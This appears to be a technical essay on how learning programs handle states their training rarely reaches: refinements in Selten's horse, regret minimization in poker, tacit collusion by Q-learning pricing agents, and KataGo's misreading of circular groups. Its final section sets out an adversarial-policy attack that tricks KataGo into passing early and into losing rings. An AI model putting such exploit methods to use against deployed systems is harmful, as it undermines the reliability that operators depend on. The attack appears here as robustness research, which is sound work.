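The horse shows how this can fail. If all three players explore at the same small rate, they do not stay at across, across and left, the equilibrium that Selten's theory recommends. Players 1 and 2 go down by accident at the same rate, so when player 3 gets a turn, the chance that player 1 was responsible is slightly above 1/2. That is more than 1/3, so player 3 learns to pick right. Player 2 then learns to go down, player 3 goes back to left, and player 2 goes back to across. In every other combination of favored actions, at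 least one player would also do better by switching. The perturbed game does have an equilibrium, but it requires players 2 and 3 to randomize in exact proportions, which ε-greedy learners cannot sustain. If player 2 explores a little more than twice as often as player 1, the recommended equilibrium becomes stable.

Neugebauer and colleagues' simulations of Selten's horse also gave mixed results. In a model where players choose better actions more often, much as in Boltzmann exploration, play approaches the trembling-hand perfect equilibria as the noise fades. But that model assumes players already respond correctly to one another's noisy behavior. When the researchers instead simulated a standard reinforcement-learning rule, play took many thousands of periods to settle. The outcome depended on where play started and was not always an equilibrium.

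Two programs with identical exploration can also tend toward different refinements if they value actions differently. Q-learning, a common method, rates each action as if the learner will choose the best action at every later step. It ignores the learner's future exploration, much as a player in quasi-perfect equilibrium ignores their own future mistakes. Sarsa, a related method, rates actions by what the learner actually goes on to do, including random moves, which is closer to Selten's version.

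Finally, the claim depends on how much experience the learner gets. Trembling-hand perfection requires the best available action in every state that has a nonzero probability of being reached, however small. Training corrects behavior in proportion to that probability. If each slip happens once in a hundred moves, a state three slips away comes up about once in a million games, so a learner that has played a hundred thousand games has probably never reached it. Many programs reduce exploration as training goes on, which makes such visits even rarer.

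## Poker programs facing opponents who make mistakes

A poker program enters an unreached state whenever its opponent makes a bet that equilibrium play rules out. Libratus, which beat a team of top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017, was built around Nash equilibrium, and so were its main rivals. Farina (2024), in *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria*, explains that this was the safe choice because professionals quickly exploit a flawed strategy, which makes it risky to depart from equilibrium on a guess about their weaknesses.

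A poker program's payoff is the money it wins, which is also what its owner wants, so the program is preference-aligned with its owner. If it plays badly in a state that equilibrium never reaches, conflicting goals are not the reason.

### How regret minimization weights each decision

The most prominent way to compute such strategies is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007. The program plays many rounds against a copy of itself and keeps a running score, called regret, for every action at every information set. Regret measures how much better the player would have done, on average, by always taking that action there. After $T$ rounds it is

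$$R^T(I,a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega^t_{-i}(I)\,\bigl[Q^t(I,a)-V^t(I)\bigr].$$

$Q^t(I,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff in round $t$ from taking action $a$ at information set $I$, and $V^t(I)$ is its expected payoff there from following its current strategy. The weight $\omega^t_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that the opponent's moves and chance would lead to $I$ if player $i$ tried to get there.

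In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Regrets of 3, 1 and −2 lead to probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If no regret is positive, the player picks at random. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so the program can reduce regret at each set separately. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium.

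One test of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) used a simplified version of two-player limit hold'em with about 1.65 trillion positions and 57 million information sets. Each round used one random deal, so only 6,378 information sets had a positive weight, and the program skipped the rest. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent within the simplified game could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the program, compared with 0.75 from a player who always folds. These figures are averages over whole hands, so they barely reflect mistakes in rare situations.

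If the opponent's strategy stops leading to an information set, the weight there falls to zero and the regrets stop changing. The program keeps what it learned in early rounds, when the opponent was still trying the move that led there. That may not be enough, because the right reply depends on which cards the opponent would hold and how it would bet later, and its strategy for those later bets can keep changing.

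The weight stays positive at an information set that only the program's own deviation would reach. In the honest-or-cheat game, suppose the principal always punishes and the agent learns by CFR, starting with even odds everywhere. After one round, concealing has a regret of 0.25 and repairing has −0.25, so from the second round on the agent's current strategy is to conceal every time. The agent is also honest every time from then on, so it never reaches the choice between concealing and repairing, but the updates there continue. Policy gradient training, by contrast, left the probability of concealing at about 0.59 here.

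However, the convergence proof applies to the average strategy, and Zinkevich and colleagues weight each round in that average by the player's own probability of reaching the set. The agent cheats only in the first round, so the average strategy at the last position is just the first round's strategy, which conceals half the time, however long training lasts. CFR finds the action with the higher payoff there, but the strategy it returns doesn't reliably choose it.

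### What the equilibrium guarantees

Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. A program that plays an exact equilibrium strategy earns at least this value on average, whatever its opponent does. If some opposing strategy could push the program's average below the value, the opponent in the equilibrium would gain by switching to it, so the two strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

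The guarantee does not require the program to take full advantage of a blunder. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, show this with a small game in which an equilibrium strategy gives up a payoff of 5. In a game of the same kind, the opponent can end play at once, for a payoff of 0 to each side, or blunder. After a blunder, the program can take 5 from the opponent or settle for 0. The game's value is 0, and a program that would settle for 0 still secures it. The opponent cannot gain by blundering, so "end play" and "settle for 0" form a Nash equilibrium, even though the program would give up the 5 it could take after a blunder.

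CFR would get this tiny game right, because the opponent blunders half the time in the first round and one visit is enough to find the better action. In larger games, a few visits often aren't enough, and experiments on small poker games show large errors in rarely reached information sets.

### Keeping every action in play

One repair is to keep the weights from reaching zero. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, made both players take every action with at least a small probability $\xi$, as in Selten's perturbed games. They applied this floor to CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. If regret matching alone would give action $a$ the probability $m(a)$, and $n$ actions are available, the player uses

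$$\xi+(1-n\xi)\,m(a).$$

With three actions and a floor of 0.01, even the best action gets at most 98%.

They tested this on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game in which each player has one private card and both share one public card, with decks of six and ten cards. To measure play in rarely reached information sets, they assumed that play had reached a given set and calculated how much the player could gain by playing as well as possible from then on. They then took the worst case over all sets, where the largest possible loss was 23 chips. The worst loss for ordinary CFR+ was about a hundred times that of the version with floors in the ten-card game, and more than ten times in the six-card game.

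The floors barely slowed learning at first, and the theoretical bound on the number of rounds is the same as for ordinary CFR. But eventually the program stops getting closer to equilibrium because the floor forces it to keep making mistakes. Floors of 0.05 and 0.1 caused substantial losses for this reason. With a floor of 0.001, play in rarely reached sets took a long time to improve because the weights there were very small. Floors between 0.005 and 0.01 gave the best results.

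Kroer and colleagues added the same floors to the excessive gap technique, a gradient-based method for computing equilibria. In ten-card Leduc, the worst loss again fell about a hundredfold, without substantially slowing the computation. The improvement seems to come from the floors and not to depend on the details of CFR.

### Computing trembling-hand perfect play

With a fixed floor, a program approaches an equilibrium of the perturbed game. The trembling-hand perfect limit, where the floor shrinks to zero, is harder to compute. Early methods used linear programs, which optimize a linear quantity under linear constraints, but the floors had to be so tiny that ordinary solvers could not handle the numbers. *Practical Exact Algorithm for Trembling-Hand Equilibrium Refinements in Games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) introduced a method that is several orders of magnitude faster and quickly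 solves games with tens of thousands of positions. Those games are still very small compared with the simplified hold'em that CFR handled in 2007.

*Last-Iterate Convergence to Trembling-Hand Perfect Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2022) presents the first method that, like CFR, makes repeated passes through the game tree and provably converges to an exact trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. The method gradually lowers the floors on action probabilities. It also adds a payoff term that rewards randomizing, which gives each perturbed game a single equilibrium for the program to follow.

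The extra term has to shrink much faster than the floors do. Bernasconi and colleagues show why with a game in which player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Row 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Row 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Player 1 never picks row 3 in equilibrium, so player 2 loses the same amount with column 1 as with column 3. If player 1 picks row 3 by mistake, player 2 loses 0.6 with column 1 but only 0.2 with column 3. Under trembling-hand perfection, player 2 therefore chooses column 2 with probability 2/3 and column 3 with probability 1/3. If the floors on action probabilities vanish before the term that rewards randomizing, that term splits the remaining 1/3 equally between columns 1 and 3, and player 2 benefits less if player 1 makes a mistake.

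Bernasconi and colleagues tested the method on Leduc, an even smaller poker game called Kuhn, and the card game Goofspiel. Its losses, averaged over all information sets, were orders of magnitude below those of CFR. By the ordinary measure of closeness to Nash equilibrium, it beat CFR in Kuhn, roughly matched it in Leduc and did worse in Goofspiel. Each pass uses simple formulas at each information set, so the method should scale better than linear programs. But they have no bound on how quickly it approaches perfect play, and the test games are far smaller than hold'em.

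Another option is to assume that only the opponent makes mistakes, which is reasonable when a machine carries out its own strategy exactly. Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, call the resulting refinement one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium and show that it takes less computation than earlier ones. They also found that it tends to do better than a Nash strategy against imperfect opponents. This result is more direct evidence of practical value than lower regret, since a program can have large regret in situations that its opponents never create.

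### Using the mistake that actually happened

The methods described so far prepare for every possible mistake before play begins. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, proposes waiting until the opponent makes a surprising move and then computing an equilibrium that allows for only that move. In this equilibrium, the opponent must make the observed move with some small total probability but is otherwise as rational as possible.

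Ganzfried illustrates this with a simplified poker game. Both players put in 50 cents. Player 1 gets a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only player 1 knows which. Player 1 then bets 0, 1 or 2, and the program, as player 2, calls or folds. In equilibrium, player 1 always bets 2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, player 1 bets 2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise bets 0. The program calls a bet of 2 with probability 1/3.

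In equilibrium, player 1 never bets 1, so the program can reply to that bet in a range of ways. If the program calls with probability $\alpha$, betting 1 instead of playing optimally costs player 1 $2/3-\alpha$ with a winning hand and $2\alpha-1$ with a losing hand, and the program gains the same amount. Neither cost can be negative in equilibrium, so $\alpha$ can be anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

| Probability of calling a bet of 1 | Program's gain if the hand is winning | Program's gain if the hand is losing |
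|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Trembling-hand perfection allows the whole range because it doesn't restrict which hand player 1 is more likely to misplay. Quasi-perfection and a version of properness allow it too. Requiring every action to have the same minimum probability does single out one reply, which is to call with probability 2/3. Accidental bets of 1 would then come equally often from winning and losing hands, so the program would do better by calling. It calls more often until the probability reaches 2/3, when player 1 becomes willing to bet 1 deliberately with some winning hands. At that point the program gains nothing when player 1 bets too little with a winning hand.

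In observable perfect equilibrium, the program calls a bet of 1 with probability 5/9. Player 1 can choose which kind of hand to misplay, and picks the one that loses less. If one kind lost less than the other, every bet of 1 would come from that kind, and the program would always call or always fold, neither of which is in the allowed range. Both mistakes must therefore lose the same amount, and the program gains 1/9 from either. No other equilibrium reply guarantees as much.

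This reasoning assumes that an opponent who makes a mistake will make the one that loses the least. But a beginner might bet 1 because it never occurred to them to bet 2. Ganzfried suggests that calling half the time would then make sense, since that is the equilibrium reply when 1 is the largest possible bet. As in the centipede game, the best response to an unexpected bet depends on why the opponent made it, and Ganzfried recommends using any available information about the opponent.

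The linear program can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size, but the poker program has to solve a new one after each surprise. Ganzfried works through only this small game, and notes that linear programs often need too much memory and run too slowly for very large games.

### Beyond zero-sum games

The theorem linking low regret to Nash equilibrium covers two-player zero-sum games, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) points out. CFR can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium even in a simplified three-player poker game. Programs based on CFR have still done very well in games with more than two players, though no theorem guarantees this. One reached superhuman play in six-player hold'em in 2019.

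In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) defines a version in which players sometimes disobey by mistake, and proves that a computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players. The algorithm relies on the ellipsoid method, which is useful for proofs but usually slow in practice.

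In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can never lower an equilibrium player's expected payoff. Outside zero-sum games, even an exact Nash equilibrium gives weaker protection, because one player's mistake can hurt both. In the honest-or-cheat game, for example, a principal who commits to punishing expects a payoff of 2 in the honest equilibrium. If the agent cheats anyway and then conceals the evidence, the agent's payoff falls from 2 to 1.5 and the principal's falls to −1.

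## Pricing algorithms forced off their usual prices

Two sellers can both profit from high prices and both lose from a price war, so pricing is not a zero-sum game. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports that two learning programs setting prices against each other settled on high prices without communicating.

Economists call high prices collusion only if a seller that cut its price would end up worse off because its rival would respond with low prices. As long as both sellers keep their prices high, the state in which the rival responds is never reached.

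Like the poker programs, each pricing program is preference-aligned with its owner, but the two sellers don't share a goal. Each would gain by undercutting a rival that didn't respond, so only the rival's expected response to a cut could make a high price a seller's best choice.

### How the sellers learn

In the main version of the experiment, each unit costs 1 to make, and the products differ enough that a seller who raises its price keeps some of its customers. When the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ earns

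$$\pi_i=(p_i-1)\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}.$$

The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium when the sellers meet only once, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes their joint profit, is about 1.93. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a seller's profit per period at these two prices.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
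|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.338 | 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

Cutting from the high price to the low one gains a seller 0.030 for one period. If both sellers then charge the low price for a period, each earns 0.115 less than it would have at the high price. A one-period price war is therefore enough to make the cut unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and a memory of both prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 states. The sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for each price in each state, or 3,375 values in all. The entry $Q(s,p)$ estimates the total discounted profit from charging $p$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-rated prices afterwards. When a seller charges $p$, earns $\pi$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates that entry:

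$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.15 in the experiment that the paper analyzes most closely, and the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.95. If an entry is 6.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the best entry in the next state is 6.20, the update changes the first entry to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03, and leaves all other entries unchanged. For comparison, monopoly profits forever would be worth 6.75, and competitive profits forever 4.46.

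The sellers explore ε-greedily, choosing a random price in period $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta$ at 0.000004, they choose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million. A session ends once both sellers' preferred prices in every state have stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

Over 1,000 sessions, the sellers earned on average 85% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would bring over competitive ones. Their prices were much closer to competitive levels when they had no memory of past prices or when the discount factor was low. At a discount factor of 0.35, they earned only 16% of the extra profit. High prices therefore seemed to depend on the sellers valuing future profits and reacting to past prices, as collusion would require.

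Calvano and colleagues then compared each seller's final strategy with a best response to the other's. In about half of the sessions, both sellers played best responses in the states they reached, so their strategies formed a Nash equilibrium. They very rarely played best responses in every state, which subgame perfection requires. Still, suboptimal choices lowered profit by an average of only 0.2% on the equilibrium path and 1.8% over all 225 states.

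### What a forced price cut triggers

Calvano and colleagues tested what the sellers would do in an unreached state by forcing one to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it most in that period. Both sellers then followed their learned strategies. When the usual price was 1.78, for instance, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. In most cases, both prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and from 1.78 it lowered the cutter's discounted profit by 3–4% on average.

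The paper interprets this pattern as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. After a small cut, both sellers went below the forced price before raising their prices again. The paper argues that this would be strange under the alternative explanation, that prices simply drift back after any disturbance.

This argument isn't conclusive, because how prices return to their usual level depends on the entries in two tables, and those entries can make prices fall before they rise. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that forced price rises also set off price wars. Punishing a price rise is odd, since it benefits the other seller. Equilibrium permits it, as they acknowledge, because a strategy may respond to any departure from the usual prices.

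Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same drop and recovery. They also reduced the market to the two prices in the table above, which leaves 16 strategies per seller and 256 pairs, few enough to check every one. In 41% of their runs, both sellers learned a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise. After one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one. The seller that cuts gains 0.030 and then loses 0.95 × 0.115, or about 0.109, so the punishment makes cutting unprofitable. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that its most successful algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift. But 53% of den Boer and colleagues' runs ended in strategy pairs that weren't equilibria.

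### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

The 15-price market has too many possible strategies to enumerate, but researchers can test the ones that sellers learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration. The pairs averaged 0.669 on a price index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Repeating the original test reproduced its result. After a forced one-period price cut, the rival lowered its price in almost every pair, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

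Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival lowered its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered just as they had after a cut.

With both tables frozen, the last two prices determine the next two. Each of the 225 states always leads to the same next state, so play must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, or 89%, all 225 states lead to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle. Prices in those pairs would recover from any disturbance, whoever caused it and whether it helped or hurt the rival. Calvano and colleagues reported almost the same figure, 92% of sessions, as a sign that cooperation was robust. Some of this recovery comes from having so few states. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared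 with 99% for trained pairs. The random pairs took about 14 periods to return, and the trained pairs took about 5.

None of this rules out punishment, since a seller could punish every departure and then return to its usual price. It matters more whether any departure can raise a seller's profit. When one seller's table is frozen, the other faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, so its best plan can be calculated exactly. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Of the 2,048 sellers, 124 were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both sellers doing so. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports a related experiment in which a learning algorithm, facing a rival with a fixed strategy, found a way to exploit it that was more complex than a single price cut.

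A single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan would raise profit, because the result depends on what the seller does after the cut. In the forced-cut test, the seller goes back to its own table in the next period. It then follows entries for states it hardly ever visits, which may lead it into a price war it could have avoided. A better plan changes those later choices too. The seller misses the extra profit because its table misjudges what would follow a cut.

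The strategies also worked only with the partner they had learned with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had tried new pairings with learning left on, and the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% before the sellers adapted to each other. According to the audit, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched learning off in a 2022 study with 20 prices, and new pairs fell back to competitive prices on average. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a program learns the quirks of its training partner instead of something generally useful. When they let each seller remember only its own last price, high prices carried over to new partners. A seller with that memory cannot detect a rival's price cut, so punishment can't have kept those prices high.

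In another test, a seller faced a scripted rival that charged a cooperative price until the seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut the rival, which ended cooperation permanently. They had no way to recognize the threat beforehand, because until they cut their price, the rival behaved exactly like one that never reacts. With learning turned off, they also couldn't learn from the punishment afterwards. In addition, all the tests began at a cooperative price that cannot have been the usual one for every pair. The result mainly shows that most sellers have no general habit of staying at a high price that a rival offers them.

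The tables could have held a real punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in the same 225-state format, one that punishes for as long as the rival undercuts and one that punishes forever.

### Why the table is out of date

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace these results to fading exploration. At first, the sellers set random prices and move through the whole table. Later, play narrows to a few states near their usual prices, and the other entries keep their starting values or reflect only a few visits.

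"Untrained" would be too strong a word for the entries in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. Random choices alone updated each entry about 20 times there, which left its starting value with only about 3% of the weight. The timing of those updates is a bigger problem. To visit a given entry purely by chance, both sellers must have chosen at random in the previous period, and the seller must choose at random again. The probability of this is roughly

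$$\frac{\varepsilon_t^{3}}{3375}=\frac{e^{-3\beta t}}{3375},$$

so a share $1-e^{-3\beta t}$ of all such visits takes place by period $t$. Half of them come in the first 58,000 periods, when each seller is still choosing at random at least 79% of the time. By period 192,000, when that figure has fallen to 46%, 90% of the visits are over. After period 400,000, an entry can expect fewer than 0.2 more. An entry for an unusual state therefore mostly records how well a price did against a rival that was behaving erratically, and the rival that the seller finally faces is very different.

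Fading exploration more slowly would not entirely solve this. A price war can deter a rival only if the rival's later prices depend on what happened, and prices chosen at random don't. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once sellers explore less than about 29% of the time. Sellers have to explore less before there is a useful punishment to learn, but by then they seldom visit the states where they would use it. This is one reason fading exploration doesn't reliably lead to trembling-hand perfection, which requires players to adjust fully to each level of mistakes before they become rarer.

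If limited experience is the cause, spreading the same training over more states should weaken coordination. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 but kept training at two million periods, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. The size of the drop probably depends on the training procedure. Calvano and colleagues trained their algorithms until strategies stopped changing, and the algorithms still earned 70% of the extra profit with 100 prices.

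Another way to test the explanation is to tell sellers what they would have earned at the prices they did not try. The audit cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which sellers used this information to update the value of every price in every period, and prices fell to the competitive level. Counterfactual regret minimization also keeps evaluating actions that a player has stopped choosing. The pricing result concerns sellers that care only about the current period, so it doesn't show how such updates would affect sellers that look ahead.

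### Does self-confirming equilibrium fit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, as some players of Selten's horse may have been. They offer this as an interpretation and do not prove it. In the simplest version of the concept, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, each player $i$'s strategy $\sigma_i$ is a best response to its belief $\mu_i$ about the others' strategies,

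$$u^i(\sigma_i,\mu_i)\ge u^i(s_i,\mu_i)\quad\text{for every alternative strategy } s_i,$$

and that belief is correct at every information set that play reaches. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which beliefs are correct everywhere.

When two sellers have settled on the monopoly price, each keeps earning the same profit $\pi$ in the same state and updating the same entry in its table. That entry moves toward $\pi/(1-\delta)$, the discounted value of the profits the seller will go on to earn, so the table is accurate about what the seller observes. The price it charges also has the highest value in that row, so it is the best choice by the seller's own estimates.

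A Q-learner stores values and has no explicit beliefs about its rival, so the concept applies only if the seller's choice would be the best response to some possible rival. One such rival would respond to any price cut by charging the competitive price forever. Against it, the best cut from the monopoly price would earn the seller about 0.41 once and 0.22 from then on, for a discounted average of 0.23. Staying at the monopoly price earns 0.34, so it is the best response. The actual rival would typically return to its usual price within about five periods, but the seller never learns this because it never cuts its price.

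Self-confirming equilibrium explains how the sellers' mistaken belief about their rival can last, but it doesn't explain why they settled on one price rather than another. The same belief would justify any shared price between the competitive and monopoly levels. The concept also leaves out the price cuts that the sellers tried early in training, which taught them about a rival that has since changed.

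*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) comes closer to explaining which price sellers settle on. It studies Q-learners that try better-rated prices more often and stop exploring after a fixed time. If their Q-tables start at zero, these sellers have a positive probability of getting stuck at a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. The same proof applies to the competitive price, so the outcome depends on which prices the sellers happen to try. The paper also identifies Q-tables that produce a punishment strategy to enforce high prices, and this strategy is subgame perfect when sellers are patient enough.

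### The case that punishment is real

The 17.5% figure comes from a training procedure that differs from the original. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed two million periods and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, and a one-period price cut was not profitable in any of the five. Better training appears to bring sellers closer to best responses, though five pairs are too few to show how often a profitable plan remains.

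Even 10.4% is hard to reconcile with the small losses that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think those losses were measured for one choice at a time, with the seller following its usual strategy afterwards. If so, the figures can be compatible. At a discount factor of 0.95, a gain repeated in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times a single gain, so improving each choice by just under 0.9% of total profit raises the total by 17.5%. An average loss of 1.8% per choice over all states would be large enough to allow this.

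However, Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy. If that is literally correct, no plan of any length would have paid in about half of their sessions, whereas the audit found that this was true of only one pair in 1,024. The difference in training may explain some of the gap. Running the full calculation on many pairs trained under the original rule would settle the matter.

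Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, do find punishment among Q-learners in the same pricing game. They copied a running market, forced a price cut in one copy, and gave both copies the same random draws, so any difference had to come from the cut. A rival maximizing only its current profit would have matched 29–44% of the cut. The Q-learners responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the original one, and the seller that cut first lost money. This rules out the possibility that the rival was only maximizing its current profit. But the forced cut lasted one period, so the test cannot detect the longer plans that were profitable in the audit.

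A proposed remedy provides weaker evidence. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, penalize a seller during training if its prices depend on whether its rival has just undercut it, and this substantially reduced collusion. They describe the idea that Q-learners punish each other as a modeling assumption. Their method also pushes the sellers' estimates toward the competitive outcome, so its success doesn't show that punishment had kept prices high.

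Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, see little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern method that stores its values and prices in neural networks, so experience with one price also changes the estimates for similar prices. Within about 50,000 periods, 36% of the forced one-period deviations were unprofitable because the rival had learned to punish them. Where punishment did not support high prices, the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. This suggests much smaller mistakes than in the audit, although the tests again covered only one-period deviations.

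Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, mostly one with 0.6 billion weights. Some trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which copies the model's last price. They learned to keep their prices high, but since that rival never cuts first, they never practiced responding to a cut. When two copies of such a model played each other, neither reacted to a forced 10% cut, and the cut was profitable. Other models trained against a rival that often undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. In normal play, two copies of one of these models charged the same high price as the first pair and earned almost the same profit, but a forced 10% cut lost money. Only four of nine runs of this second kind of training produced a pair that made such a cut unprofitable.

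The rival kept cheating when the models matched its price cuts. Only a price war would have stopped it, and the war would have been worth its cost. But each model started one in only 5 to 23 of its roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, and none learned to use it. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price and had thirty times as much experience, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs. Tran and Yu then forced the 0.6-billion-parameter model to start a price war in one of every ten responses to cheating. It learned to start them in all four runs, but in three of those runs its copies did so only in states like those where training had forced a price war.

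## Go programs facing positions self-play never produced

Researchers have also used Go for a larger test of adding missing states to a program's training. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

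KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is far stronger than the best human players. It is trained to win, which is also what its users want, so conflicting goals cannot explain the blunders described here.

### How self-play misses circular groups

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the rest of the process in a 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A search tries promising moves and replies, applies the network to the resulting positions, and revises the first estimates. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself, searching before each move, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the eventual winner. A better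 network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

The training data therefore come from positions that two copies of the same program reached. As in policy gradient training, a mistake in a position the copies hardly ever reach has almost no effect on what the program learns.

Circular groups are very rare. Their stones form a ring, usually around some enemy stones. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested why the network misjudges them. It seems to count liberties by following a group in every direction until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network counts the same liberties several times. Suppose a ring has four liberties and the enemy group racing to capture it has six. The ring should lose that race, but a network that counts the ring's liberties three times counts twelve and rates it as safe.

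Wu estimates that this way of counting works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and some rings that the network misjudges survive anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings correctly.

Self-play is also unlikely to expose the mistake, because both players share it. A copy of KataGo would attack a ring only if its network rated the attack as promising, and that network rates the ring as safe. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. Similarly, the pricing programs never cut their prices and so never learned how a rival would respond.

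Random exploration would hardly help, because an attack takes many moves that the program would not normally choose. If an attack needed ten such moves, and exploration chose each with a probability of one in a hundred, all ten would be played in about one game in $10^{20}$. KataGo's current training run, which began in 2020, had produced only about 95 million games by mid-2026.

### An attack trained against a frozen opponent

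Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by training a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023, first released in 2022). The attacking program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It searched ahead as KataGo does, except that it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It started by playing randomly against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger versions and more search.

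The first attacker trained this way won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This one leads KataGo to build a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

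The new attacker also beat the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1,000,000 visits | 82% |
| 10,000,000 visits | 72% |

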